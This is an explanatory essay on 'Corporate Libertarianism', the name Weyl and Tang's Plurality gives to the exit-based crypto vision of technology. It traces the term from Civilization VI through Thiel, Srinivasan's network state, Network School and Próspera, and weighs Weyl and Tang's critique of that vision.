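# Corporate Libertarianism: the name Weyl and Tang's Plurality gives to the exit-based, crypto vision of technology

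## What does "Corporate Libertarianism" mean, and where does the name come from?

Corporate Libertarianism is a term from E. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang's *Plurality* (2024), a book about technology and democracy. The name comes from a computer game, and it refers to a vision of the future in which cryptography, markets and the freedom to leave take over most of what politics does now. Weyl and Tang count it as one of three visions competing to shape technology this century, and they reject it.

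Weyl is an American economist at Microsoft. Tang, a programmer and activist, became Taiwan's first minister for digital affairs in 2022. According to a TIME profile of Tang, *Plurality* grew out of a blog post by Weyl, who remained its main author, though more than 100 other people contributed and some wrote whole chapters. They worked in the open on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code, and released the text into the public domain. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the Ethereum blockchain, introduced Weyl and Tang to each other in 2018, and his praise appears on *Plurality*'s *Endorsements* page. Weyl and Tang object to a politics that grew up around crypto, not to everyone who works on it.

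In *A Widening Gulf*, an early chapter of *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang introduce the three visions through an analogy with political ideologies. Most people accept that a society can organise itself around communism, capitalism, fascism, theocracy or some mixture, and that each has its strengths and needs certain conditions to work. Weyl and Tang argue that technology is similar. Some futures are easy to reach, some hard and some impossible, but several remain open, and each combines an idea of society with the technology that would make it possible. Societies choose among these futures largely through the technologies they fund.

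Weyl and Tang's evidence comes partly from comparing countries. China has built a regime of surveillance, while Taiwan, Estonia and India have each built some form of digital democracy. Their other evidence is historical. In the 1980s people heralded an AI revolution, but the personal computer defined the decade. This is good evidence that forecasts of a single inevitable path tend to fail. It is weaker evidence that anybody chose the path taken, since AI may simply not have worked well enough yet. Weyl and Tang hold that public research funding, after a long lag, determines much of what works, and they trace the recent boom in private investment in AI and crypto to earlier government funding.

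### The three visions

Synthetic Technocracy, or Technocracy for short, centres on AI. Its adherents expect machines to outdo people at most kinds of thinking and to make material goods cheap and plentiful. They usually want a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because the gains might otherwise go to whoever controls the machines. They also want strong and often central limits on who can use AI, because it might escape human control.

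Corporate Libertarianism centres on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Its adherents expect cryptography and computer networks to replace politics and collective organisation, so that individuals can trade in markets that no government regulates.

The technology Corporate Libertarians prize most is the blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Each computer keeps a copy and checks new entries against agreed rules. Each batch of entries carries a mathematical fingerprint of the batch before it, so nobody can alter an old batch unnoticed. Bitcoin uses a blockchain to run a currency without a central bank. Web3 extends the idea to online services in general, using code on a blockchain instead of a company's private database to record who owns what and under which rules. The political hope is that if no single party controls the ledger, a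 government that wants to freeze someone's property has, at least in principle, no bank to instruct.

Weyl and Tang call their own position Digital Democracy, or Plurality. Its supporters want technology that helps different social groups live together and cooperate, such as software that summarises what thousands of people have written so that they can deliberate together. They hope for many overlapping communities that govern themselves democratically, and they would strengthen existing institutions while building new ones. Weyl and Tang see this as the way through what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the "narrow corridor", the space between social collapse and authoritarian rule in which free societies survive. Weyl and Tang think crypto pushes societies towards collapse and AI pushes them towards authoritarian rule.

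The economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice" help distinguish Corporate Libertarianism from Digital Democracy. In 1970 Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Parents who dislike a school, for example, can move their child elsewhere or stand for the school board. Weyl (2022), in *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*, lists exit among the values of Corporate Libertarianism and voice among those of Digital Democracy. He lists neither for Synthetic Technocracy, which makes sense because people have less reason to leave or argue if experts can work out the best answer.

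### From a strategy game to a book

Civilization is a series of strategy games, created by Sid Meier, in which the player leads a people from prehistory into the future and picks forms of government along the way. In a press release, 2K's *Sid Meier's Civilization VI* (2018), the publisher announced an expansion called *Gathering Storm* for 14 February 2019. It added a new era of speculative technologies and "civics", the game's word for social and political ideas. Among the additions were three late governments: Corporate Libertarianism, Digital Democracy and Synthetic Technocracy. A player reaches Corporate Libertarianism through a civic called Venture Politics, and according to the Civilization Wiki building a uranium mine speeds this up. (For Digital Democracy, the player needs to own a rock band.)

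The *Corporate Libertarianism* entry in the Civilopedia, the game's encyclopedia, starts from the legal convention that corporations are persons with rights. It describes a hypothetical system in which people take part in politics mainly through corporate identities. The government exists chiefly to enforce contracts, and markets run most other things, on the theory that an efficient solution will win without anyone imposing it. The entry also mentions an objection libertarians themselves might raise, that an agreement between a strong party and a weak one can be coercive.

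In the game, a city gains 10 per cent production from a Commercial Hub (a trading district) or an Encampment (a military one), and the player's stockpiles of certain resources grow faster, but science falls by 10 per cent. The government has three slots for military policies and only one for economic policy, so it suits fighting at least as well as trading. The designers chose these numbers to balance the game, so they aren't evidence about real societies. Weyl added the connection to cryptography, blockchains and leaving one's country, none of which appear in the entry.

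Weyl did so in his essay of 17 February 2022. He assumed that only ideologies with a coherent picture of future technology are likely to thrive, and he used the game's three governments as candidates, "without taking a computer game too seriously". He described each under much the same headings: a description, values, favourite technologies, canonical texts, leading figures, inspiring fiction and model cases. For Corporate Libertarianism, the texts include *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1990s book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, and the figures include the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. The table gives some of Weyl's other entries.

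| | Corporate Libertarianism | Synthetic Technocracy | Digital Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Decentralisation, individualism, entrepreneurship, exit | Optimisation, abundance, science, meritocracy | Pluralism, compromise, deliberation, voice |
| Where sovereignty lies | Individuals, businesses, tightly aligned communities | All humanity, or existing nation states | Intersecting social groups, old and new |
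| Favourite organisations | Markets, start-ups, charismatic leaders | Universities, research collaborations, bureaucracies | Civil society, cooperatives, local governments |
| Favourite technologies | Blockchains, cryptography, floating cities, virtual worlds | AI, computer emulation of brains | Personal computers, wikis, online deliberation |
| Model cases | The crypto economy, Hong Kong before 2017 | Singapore, South Korea, China (for a Chinese faction) | Estonia, Taiwan, Wikipedia |

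Weyl opposed Corporate Libertarianism and admitted that he wrote as a partisan. He tried to be fair to how each of the three camps sees itself, invited their members to correct him, and expected most people to fall somewhere between the camps. But he chose whom to list in each camp by his own judgement, and he offered no survey of what those people believe.

Two years later, Weyl and Tang used the same scheme in *A Widening Gulf*. They credit the game for the names, admit that these are "a bit awkward", and shorten "Corporate Libertarianism" to "Libertarianism". But they think the names broadly capture "the great techno-ideological debate of our time", much as communism, fascism and democracy captured that of the twentieth century.

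The shorter name, "Libertarianism", is easy to confuse with lower-case libertarianism, an older and much wider political tradition that puts individual liberty first. Many people in that tradition have no interest in Bitcoin. Weyl and Tang add to the confusion by switching between the capital and the small letter while discussing the same group.

Weyl and Tang also stretch the term. For most of the chapter, Libertarianism is the outlook of a community around crypto that the mainstream media seldom discuss. Later they write that Libertarianism has dominated policy for half a century, by which they mean the turn to free markets, with its deregulation, privatisation and tax cuts. They say the two share the claim that technology has made collective control of the economy impossible. The overlap is real but thin, since a legislator who voted for a tax cut in the 1980s did not necessarily expect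 cryptography to dissolve the state. On the book's website, Weyl and Tang also use "techno-libertarianism", which is clearer than either of the other names.

### What "corporate" adds

In the game, a "corporation" can be a single person, and the word describes the legal form in which people act. In Weyl's essay, "corporate" fits the admiration for founders. Corporate Libertarians, as he describes them, want entrepreneurs to take on jobs that usually belong to politics, up to and including running cities or nations. The category has little to do with large companies and their lobbyists, though new readers will probably think of them first. The word is useful because it distinguishes this group from the many libertarians who want a smaller state but leave open what should fill the gap. The people Weyl has in mind would fill it with new ventures, which residents could join or leave much as customers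 do.

Weyl writes that Corporate Libertarians expect and welcome the decline of "legacy" corporations, along with that of nation states and unions. He associates the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind with Synthetic Technocracy. He calls "big tech" companies an enemy of Digital Democracy, but his description of Corporate Libertarianism would allow its adherents to dislike them too.

### Thiel's pairing and older uses of the words

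Thiel had made part of the same distinction a year before the game's expansion came out. On 31 January 2018 he appeared at Stanford's Hoover Institution with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and spoke of forces of centralisation and decentralisation in technology and politics. "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," he said, as Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) reported. In a later talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he said AI is communist because it is centralised. He also thought that people readily call crypto libertarian but are unwilling to call AI communist.

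Weyl's essay later named Thiel as a leading Corporate Libertarian and Hoffman as a leading Synthetic Technocrat, placing the two men on that stage in opposite camps. Thiel's scheme has only two positions, and *Plurality* aims to add a third. Speaking to TIME, Weyl compared the situation to the 1930s, when fascism and communism were fighting for supremacy and liberal democracy was the other option.

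Before *Plurality* used it, "corporate libertarianism" referred to views that favour large corporations. David Korten's *When Corporations Rule the World*, a critique of globalisation first published in 1995, applies "corporate libertarian" to people who praise free markets but whose policies, he argues, really free global corporations from public control. He contrasts them with "true libertarians", who oppose coercion by any institution. Wayne Visser's digest of the book calls Korten's own alternative "democratic pluralism", though the resemblance to *Plurality*'s title is a coincidence. The media scholar Victor Pickard uses "corporate libertarianism" for an ideology that puts the rights of media corporations above everyone else's. He traces it to American policy battles of the 1940s, first in *America's Battle for Media Democracy* (2014) and then in the article *The US stands as a cautionary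 tale* (2015).

"Cyberlibertarianism" is closer in subject but covers far more people. David Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left* (Jacobin, 2013) uses it for the belief that the spread of computers brings democracy and freedom by itself. Golumbia credits the term to critics of Silicon Valley in the 1990s and argues that many on the left hold the belief without noticing where it comes from. His posthumous last book applies the term very broadly. According to a hostile review in Logos, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, he counts the legal scholar Yochai Benkler and the novelist Cory Doctorow as cyberlibertarians. Weyl's essay names both as leading figures of Digital Democracy.

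## Whom does the label describe, and what do they want?

In his 2022 essay, Weyl names six leading Corporate Libertarians. Three are investors: Thiel, who co-founded PayPal; Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase. Two are writers: Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, and Nick Land, a British philosopher. The sixth, Patri Friedman, promotes floating cities. All six want to make it easier to leave a bad government, but they disagree about what people should leave it for.

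### Money that officials cannot reach

The individualist version of the idea comes from *The Sovereign Individual*, which Davidson, an American investment writer, and Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, published in 1997, twelve years before Bitcoin. (Thiel wrote the preface to a 2020 reissue.) The book argues that governments survive through violence, by protecting property and threatening to take it, and that technology determines how much revenue the threat raises. The owner of a steelworks couldn't move it, so the tax office could demand a lot. Someone who sells software or financial advice can work from almost anywhere. If they also keep their savings in encrypted digital money, officials will struggle to find the money, let alone seize it.

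Davidson and Rees-Mogg conclude that states will have to compete for such people. They compare taxpayers to cows that a farmer keeps in a field for milking, and write, "Soon, the cows will have wings." Small differences in tax matter because savings compound. A person who avoids $5,000 of tax every year and invests it at 10 per cent, a generous return, has about $2.2 million after forty years. Davidson and Rees-Mogg predict that as the rich leave, welfare states will lose the money they redistribute, and smaller jurisdictions will take over much of those states' work. They also expect many people with ordinary skills in rich countries to lose income and to resent it.

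### Leaving instead of voting

Srinivasan's case relies less on hidden money. *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit* (2013), his talk to start-up founders, takes up Hirschman's distinction between voice and exit. A programmer who dislikes an open-source project can submit a correction or copy the code and start a rival version, and a citizen can vote or emigrate. Srinivasan's father grew up in India in a house with a dirt floor, and he left because his vote could not have fixed the economy within his lifetime. Google's founders would have changed little at Microsoft as employees 26,000 and 26,001, so they had to build an alternative that Microsoft would want to imitate.

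Srinivasan proposed "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". He didn't want to fight the American government, given its military power. Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control* reported that he wanted people who liked the old system to be able to keep it. Exit could also be partial, such as reading Reddit instead of watching television. He thought that exit helps people who stay behind, because their governments can copy whatever works elsewhere without having taken the risk. This is the most attractive part of the argument, because exit then provides evidence for voters as well as a way to escape them.

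In *The Education of a Libertarian*, a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He had given up on persuading voters and looked for an escape from politics in cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea.

Yarvin went further in *Patchwork*, a series of blog posts from 2008 that imagined thousands of small sovereign corporations in place of today's countries. Shareholders would own each one and appoint a chief executive with complete authority over its territory. Residents would have no vote, but they could move. Yarvin expected the ability to leave to protect them, because a chief executive who treated residents badly would lose their rent, and shareholders would then have a reason to appoint someone else. The argument holds only if residents can afford to move and a better territory will admit them.

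### The liberal case for exit

Some people who have no interest in crypto, or in rule by chief executives, have also defended exit. They argue that it lets groups with incompatible values live in peace. If a town has one school and must decide whether the day starts with prayer, a vote leaves up to half the parents unhappy. With two schools, both groups can have what they want without having to win the debate, though the debate may still be worth having.

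The philosopher Robert Nozick developed this thought in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ so much that no single community could be the best one for all of them, so a utopia should be a framework in which people can found, join and leave many communities. The communities within this libertarian framework needn't be libertarian themselves. One might hold all property in common and another might enforce strict religious rules, provided that the members chose to live there and can leave. Nozick saw that the framework would need some central authority to settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave. He also saw that children are a hard case, since they haven't chosen their community.

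The blogger Scott Alexander turned a similar idea into a story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Settlers with clashing values spread out over a large group of islands and run each one as they like. A central government stops the islands from attacking or polluting one another. It also makes sure every child learns about the other islands and every adult can leave. The economist Robin Hanson wants variety for a different reason. He argues for "deep multiculturalism", in which groups differ in their basic norms and not only in food and dress. He worries that if the whole world drifts into one culture, it will have few alternatives to learn from when that culture goes wrong.

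These arguments are the best defence of exit, and they also show that exit needs a government of some kind. A blockchain can protect a person's savings from an island's rulers, but it can't make the rulers let that person leave. Weyl lists Alexander as a leading Synthetic Technocrat and includes Alexander's and Hanson's blogs among that camp's canonical texts. This is awkward for his classification, because it means the liberal case for exit doesn't belong to a single camp.

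### Keto Kosher, step by step

Srinivasan turned his talk into a plan in *The Network State*, a book he put online in 2022. Two of its chapters show in some detail what he wants. *The One Commandment* describes an imagined sugar-free society called Keto Kosher, and *On Network States* sets out general rules for societies of this kind.

In Srinivasan's plan, a founder begins with a moral claim, such as that sugar does serious harm and the authorities got it wrong. The founder tells the history of the US government's food pyramid, which recommended plenty of grain and which Srinivasan blames for helping to cause the obesity epidemic, and then recruits people online who agree. Srinivasan calls the result a "startup society" and advises changing only one rule of ordinary life, because nobody can design a whole society from scratch. Applicants have to show that they share the cause, perhaps through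 their writing, their career or the time they have given, and shouldn't be admitted just because they can pay.

Once the members can act as a group, they form what Srinivasan calls a "network union". He suggests, for example, that they could order glucose monitors in bulk. The members then pool money to buy property in many countries, starting with apartment buildings and gyms and, if all goes well, moving on to small towns. The internet connects the sites into a "network archipelago", and the society bans sugar and processed food at the border of each one.

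A "network state" is the final stage, and it needs diplomatic recognition from an existing government. To earn that, a society would publish a census on a blockchain. Srinivasan's illustrative figures are 10,000 residents, an annual income of $1 billion and 10 million square metres of property. He says Keto Kosher could do without recognition, since people can ban sugar from their own buildings under existing law. But he says a society in which anyone may buy or sell any medical product would need recognition from a government, such as Malta's or that of an American state, willing to shield it from the US Food and Drug Administration.

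Members of every such society sign a "social smart contract". Srinivasan's term combines Rousseau's social contract with the smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. By signing, a member gives the society's administrator limited powers over their digital accounts. The member might also pay a deposit, and their blockchain username would open the doors of the society's buildings. If someone in Keto Kosher kept smuggling in chocolate, the society could hold an online trial, then freeze the smuggler's deposit and temporarily lock them out of every building. It couldn't imprison anyone. Until a government recognises the society, Srinivasan would leave physical crime to the local police.

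Srinivasan gives the founder a great deal of power because he thinks somebody must be able to make hard decisions without general agreement. A founder may share this power, but Srinivasan warns that power is easier to give away than to gather. Members need not have a vote. He considers the government legitimate because everyone chose to join and can leave to start a rival society. He calls this a "100% democracy", as opposed to the "51%" kind, where a majority outvotes everyone else.

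Srinivasan compares the arrangement to Ford, whose customers don't care how the company governs itself and whose employees can quit if they object. He concedes that the comparison fails for a company as hard to avoid as Google, whose users might deserve some say. That concession could also apply to his own societies, since someone whose home, savings and friends are all in Keto Kosher may find leaving harder than giving up a search engine.

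### What exists in 2026

None of the projects has diplomatic recognition so far. The closest to Srinivasan's plan is his own Network School, which he opened in 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a largely empty Chinese-built development in southern Malaysia. It offered lodging, meals, a gym and technology workshops for about $1,500 a month. According to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026), the first group had 128 participants and the project grew to several hundred guests at a time.

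Network School closed in July 2026. Malaysia generally doesn't admit Israeli passport holders, and people on social media alleged that Israelis had joined using second passports. Srinivasan rejected the accusations and halted an expansion worth RM500 million, as Mustaffa reported in *Network School* (2026). Immigration officials identified 430 people linked to the project. They questioned 379 foreigners and found no evidence of illegal activity, according to Malaysiakini's Tamil-language report on the closure (2026). The city council still revoked the school's business licence on 21 July, saying that the school had broken its conditions and misused its premises.

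The next day Srinivasan signed a memorandum with Kazakhstan for a new campus, as Ang reported in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (2026). By October he had a plan for communities there with housing, training and jobs, as Fernandez described in *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán* (2026). Exit worked in the sense that he found another host within a day, but a city council had closed the Malaysian campus by withdrawing an ordinary licence, and the residents had to leave.

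Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has had much more legal power. It is a ZEDE, a type of special zone that Honduras created in 2013. In a ZEDE, a private company can write many of its own rules, run its own courts and set its own taxes. The Honduran Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022. Próspera's American parent company then claimed almost $11 billion from Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's tribunal for disputes between investors and states. In 2024 Honduras withdrew from ICSID, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional.

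Honduras has since rejoined ICSID, but Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) says the zones "remain legally void". Próspera still operates, and in July it agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reported that in September the state's attorneys filed a complaint against two people with links to Próspera, and the company asked the government for talks. The zones were a central issue in the Honduran elections of 2021 and 2025. In October, *Honduras* (2026), from the left-wing outlet Tercera Información, described a new push to revive them and popular movements organising against it. Próspera's residents may have opted in,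 but their neighbours on Roatán had no such choice and have voiced their opposition.

Some experiments avoid needing a new legal system by being temporary. In 2023 Buterin organised Zuzalu, which Longreads counts among the network states. About 200 people lived together in Montenegro for two months.

### How well the label fits

*The Sovereign Individual*, with its mobile individuals and hidden savings, fits Weyl and Tang's definition of Libertarianism well, but Srinivasan's *The Network State* does not. His short definition of a network state (quoted by Open Source Ecology) starts with "a highly aligned online community", and he wants its members to share a moral purpose and feel like a nation. One of his examples, Keto Kosher, would regulate what its members eat. A reviewer for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, observed that Srinivasan intends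 his book as a set of specifications for any network state, "even illiberal ones". Weyl's 2022 essay fits Srinivasan's view better, because it allows sovereignty to lie with "tightly aligned communities" as well as with individuals.

Yarvin fits the word "corporate" better than the word "libertarian". He has little faith in individual liberty as a political principle, and the state in *Patchwork* is stronger within its borders than most governments today. He has since argued for a chief executive or monarch over the whole United States. Leaving a country that size is much harder than leaving a small *Patchwork* realm, so the proposal loses the protection that exit offered in the original.

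Thiel has funded both a project to escape the state and a company that equips it. In 2008 he helped Friedman start the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating cities. Five years earlier he had co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. One can reconcile the two, for example by arguing that free societies need defending until something better exists. But if he expected cryptography to make governments powerless, he was taking a risk by building a company that depends on their contracts.

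Andreessen is hard to place because Weyl and Tang sort people partly by their favourite technology. His firm is a major investor in crypto, and in his 2013 talk Srinivasan quoted him predicting that the number of countries would double, triple or quadruple. Yet in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Weyl and Tang quote at the head of their chapter, Andreessen calls for AI to advance as fast as possible. He still isn't a Technocrat in their sense, because he rejects a universal basic income and opposes central control of AI. He likes both crypto and AI and wants entrepreneurs to build them with little interference, a position that is hard to express in the three-way scheme.

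The weakest entry is Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who shares allies with Thiel but not the vision that the label describes. Weyl listed him in 2022 among the American politicians closest to Corporate Libertarianism, but also listed "tech critics" among the things that Corporate Libertarians hate. Hawley had published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* the year before. *Plurality* cites him, alongside the British socialist Jeremy Corbyn, as an example of politicians' growing hostility to the technology industry. In 2025 Hawley co-sponsored a bill to make developers of advanced AI submit their systems for federal testing.

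### The alliance with nationalists

Hawley's place on the list reflects a real puzzle. People who want to weaken the nation state have supported politicians who want to strengthen it. *Plurality* gives several examples, including Thiel's funding of Donald Trump and his job for Sebastian Kurz, a former chancellor of Austria. Another is that the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg is the son of William Rees-Mogg. The last of these is poor evidence, since people often disagree with their fathers. (He also lost his seat in Parliament in 2024.)

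Weyl and Tang offer two explanations. Both groups may dislike what they see as a dominant left-wing culture. Or some libertarians may welcome nationalism because they expect it to hasten the collapse of nation states. Weyl and Tang attribute this "accelerationist" attitude to Yarvin, Davidson and Rees-Mogg.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. Thiel co-wrote *The Diversity Myth* (1995), an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford, and Yarvin calls universities and the press "the Cathedral" because he thinks they enforce a progressive creed. But Thiel gave another reason when he endorsed Trump at the 2016 Republican convention. He said "fake culture wars only distract us from our economic decline" and complained about stagnation, foreign wars and a government that no longer worked.

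The second explanation is harder to reconcile with what the three men wrote. Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted a nationalist backlash, but they presented it mainly as a danger that the mobile rich should prepare to escape. In his blogging days, Yarvin told readers to stay out of politics, and he has always valued order. Land, who has written in favour of letting capitalism break down existing institutions, would be a better example of an accelerationist.

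Policy is a more ordinary motive. When Andreessen backed Trump in July 2024, he said he objected to President Biden's approach to crypto and AI and to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (the rise in value of assets the owner hasn't sold). Trump had also promised to build new "Freedom Cities" on federal land. In *Trump's weird new 'freedom cities' and the Network State cult* (2024), the journalist Gil Duran, a fierce critic of the network state movement, called the promise a bow to Thiel and noted that Thiel and Andreessen fund Pronomos Capital, a firm that invests in new cities. The timing doesn't prove a causal link between the promise and Andreessen's support. But a new city on federal land would need the federal government's permission, so anyone who wants to build one has a reason to support a friendly president.

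J. D. Vance's career shows how close the alliance has become. *Plurality* describes him as a Thiel protégé who won a Senate seat in 2022, and he became vice president in January 2025. Vance once worked for an investment firm that Thiel co-founded, and Thiel gave about $15 million to support his Senate campaign. On a 2021 podcast, Vance cited Yarvin while arguing that Trump, if he won again, should fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with loyalists.

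He doesn't share Srinivasan's idea of a nation, though. Accepting the vice-presidential nomination in 2024, Vance said that America is a homeland and not just an idea, and that people will fight for their home but not for abstractions. By that standard, a nation that recruits its members online around a dislike of sugar would be an abstraction. At an Andreessen Horowitz conference in March 2025, Vance spoke about the tension between technology optimists and right-wing populists and called himself "a proud member of both tribes". He argued that new technology would raise American workers' wages if the country also limited immigration and brought factories home. Both policies need a strong national government that can enforce its borders.

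## Why do Weyl and Tang reject this vision, and does their case hold?

Weyl and Tang argue that Corporate Libertarians misunderstand what makes a person, a more basic objection than Vance's disagreement with Srinivasan about what makes a nation. They also argue that crypto and social media harm democracy and that free-market policy has a poor economic record. In separate essays, Weyl argues that the movement's best-known predictions failed and, with two co-authors, that a network state would make it easier to leave a country than to leave the network state itself. These arguments seriously weaken the case for the network state, but they have much less force against the simpler idea that people should be able to hold money no government can freeze.

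### A person belongs to many groups

In *Plurality*'s *Connected Society* chapter, Weyl and Tang explain their social theory, which they take from Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who wrote about city life around 1900. Someone in an isolated village spends most of her life among her kin, who supply most of her identity. In a city she might work with one set of people, worship with another and support a football team with a third. Each extra group makes it less likely that anyone else belongs to exactly the same ones. On this view people become individuals because they belong to many groups, so a theory that starts with ready-made individuals treats a result of social life as its starting point.

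Weyl and Tang apply similar reasoning to property, drawing on the nineteenth-century American writer Henry George. George imagined a settler who claims a large plot on an empty savannah. Later settlers build close to her for company, schools and wells. A few generations on, her descendants own the middle of a city and are rich through little effort. Weyl and Tang argue that homeowners in the San Francisco Bay Area likewise did little to make their land so valuable, and that Stanford, the state of California and the US government can each claim only part of the credit. If Weyl and Tang are right, absolute private ownership leaves out most of the people who create the value.

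Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, quotes the passage in which Weyl and Tang use this theory to criticize Libertarianism. They write that the Libertarian's central aspiration is "the sovereignty of the atomistic individual", or in some versions that of a "homogeneous and tightly aligned group". They need the second version because Srinivasan wants his members to feel like a nation, so a charge of atomism alone would not apply to him.

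The economist Friedrich Hayek had already answered the charge of atomism in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), where he called the idea that individualism assumes isolated people "the silliest of the common misunderstandings." He accepted that society forms a person's whole character, but argued that to understand a society, one has to look at what individuals do and how they expect others to behave. Their actions often produce institutions that nobody designed. Weyl and Tang cite Alexis de Tocqueville for the view that democracy depends on a rich civic life, but Hayek also claims him, as one of the greatest of the true individualists.

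Hayek's reply defends lower-case libertarianism better than it defends Srinivasan. Hayek also attacked a "false" individualism that trusts only consciously designed institutions. He associated it with Descartes and Rousseau and thought it led to collectivism. A society that begins with a founder and a rule about sugar, and whose members sign a digital version of Rousseau's contract, looks a lot like what he was attacking. Srinivasan would answer that a good founder discovers an existing community rather than inventing one.

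Simmel is also an awkward ally for Weyl and Tang, because he saw both markets and choice as sources of the varied lives they value. Nicholas Spykman's *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925) summarises his view that money made many overlapping groups possible. A medieval corporation, such as a guild, involved a member's whole life, while shareholders in a modern company may contribute only money, so people who would never share a church can own it together. People also join modern groups for reasons of their own, as Spykman explains, and it is usually easier to leave a group one has chosen than one's family or village. Weyl and Tang partly agree with Simmel, since they write that supporters of Plurality shouldn't wish markets away.

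By Simmel's standard, Bitcoin is fairly harmless, because its users commit only money. Keto Kosher, which would extend to its members' homes and meals, is much closer to the guild. In *The Network State*, Srinivasan allows people to belong to several network states, but he wants each one to come close to a complete graph, a network in which everyone has a tie to everyone else. Among 10,000 residents, that would mean almost 50 million friendships. He admits that real societies would fall short of this, but his ideal is still a single dense circle rather than the many loose, overlapping ones Simmel described.

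Even if Simmel was right about where individuals come from, it doesn't follow that groups should have more power over them. A woman shaped by her family and church may have good reasons to leave both. In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) argues that institutions should recognise groups as more than the sum of their members. His examples include Lebanon, where religious communities divide up the top offices, and Mussolini's Italy, where representation by industry replaced the national parliament. Weyl doesn't recommend either system. He wants groups to answer to their members and the list of recognised groups to change as society does. But somebody has to decide which groups to recognise, and the right to leave helps protect people when that decision is a bad one.

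### Does crypto weaken democracy?

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang call social media, cryptography and some financial technology "anti-social". They say these technologies isolate people, polarise politics, weaken law enforcement and help financial markets escape democratic control. Because they hope to reconcile technologists with defenders of democracy, they openly accept each side's complaints "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence".

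The evidence on polarisation is imperfect, as two studies in Weyl and Tang's own footnotes show. Both are by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. In the first, published in 2017, the economists combined eight measures of polarisation among American adults and found that it had grown most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. It rose more among people over 65, for example, than among people under 40. In the second, they compared twelve rich countries over four decades. Polarisation rose in six of them, most in the United States, and fell in the other six, although the internet spread through all twelve.

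These results don't completely rule out social media as a cause. Politicians and journalists use it heavily, so it could affect even a pensioner who only watches television. Another study in the footnotes gives Weyl and Tang some support. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, and their views on policy became less polarised, though they knew less about the news.

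A bigger problem for the argument is that Facebook isn't a Corporate Libertarian technology. One company runs it and decides who may speak, and Weyl himself has described it as the kind of centralised network that *The Sovereign Individual* disdains. So evidence against Facebook is weak evidence against replacing such companies with blockchains.

The complaints about crypto itself are stronger. Weyl and Tang cite research on fraud, gambling and tax evasion, all familiar problems to anyone who has followed the industry. Their point about law enforcement holds only in part, because most blockchains are public and police can trace payments on them. In 2022 American investigators seized Bitcoin then worth $3.6 billion, which they had traced to the 2016 theft from the Bitfinex exchange.

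In another footnote, Weyl and Tang discuss the #EndSARS protests of October 2020, in which young Nigerians opposed the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, a police unit notorious for extortion and killings. When organisers had trouble receiving donations through banks, they turned to Bitcoin, and Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, asked his followers to contribute. Weyl and Tang concede that in fragile democracies such disruption "could be an ally of democracy", but they worry that a foreign billionaire may misunderstand a movement and divide it.

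This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. Cryptography that stops officials from freezing money protects fraudsters and protesters alike, so its effect on democracy depends a lot on the officials. The exception can't be confined to fragile states either. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to freeze bank accounts linked to a truckers' protest against Covid rules, a case that Srinivasan cites. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the use of those powers had been unreasonable. Defenders of exit can point to the freeze, while defenders of voice can point to the ruling, though it came two years too late to help people while their accounts were frozen.

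### The economy since the 1970s

Weyl and Tang's economic case rests on total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress. In the United States it grew about twice as fast from the 1920s to the 1970s as it did before or has since. Over fifty years, for example, growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies output by about 2.7, while growth of 1 per cent multiplies it by about 1.6.

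Inequality then rose as growth slowed. In the mid-century decades, incomes grew at a similar rate for most Americans and a little more slowly at the very top. Since then, only the incomes of the top 1 per cent have grown faster than the mid-century average.

Weyl and Tang blame one rival, Technocracy, for a turn towards automation, and the other, Libertarianism, for the belief that free markets know best. They support the charge against Technocracy with work by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the mid-century decades, new kinds of work roughly made up for the jobs that machines took over, but more recently they haven't. Weyl and Tang don't defend the charge against Libertarianism. They decline to review the evidence because they suspect that most readers have already made up their minds, and they refer readers to other writing, including an earlier book that one of them co-wrote.

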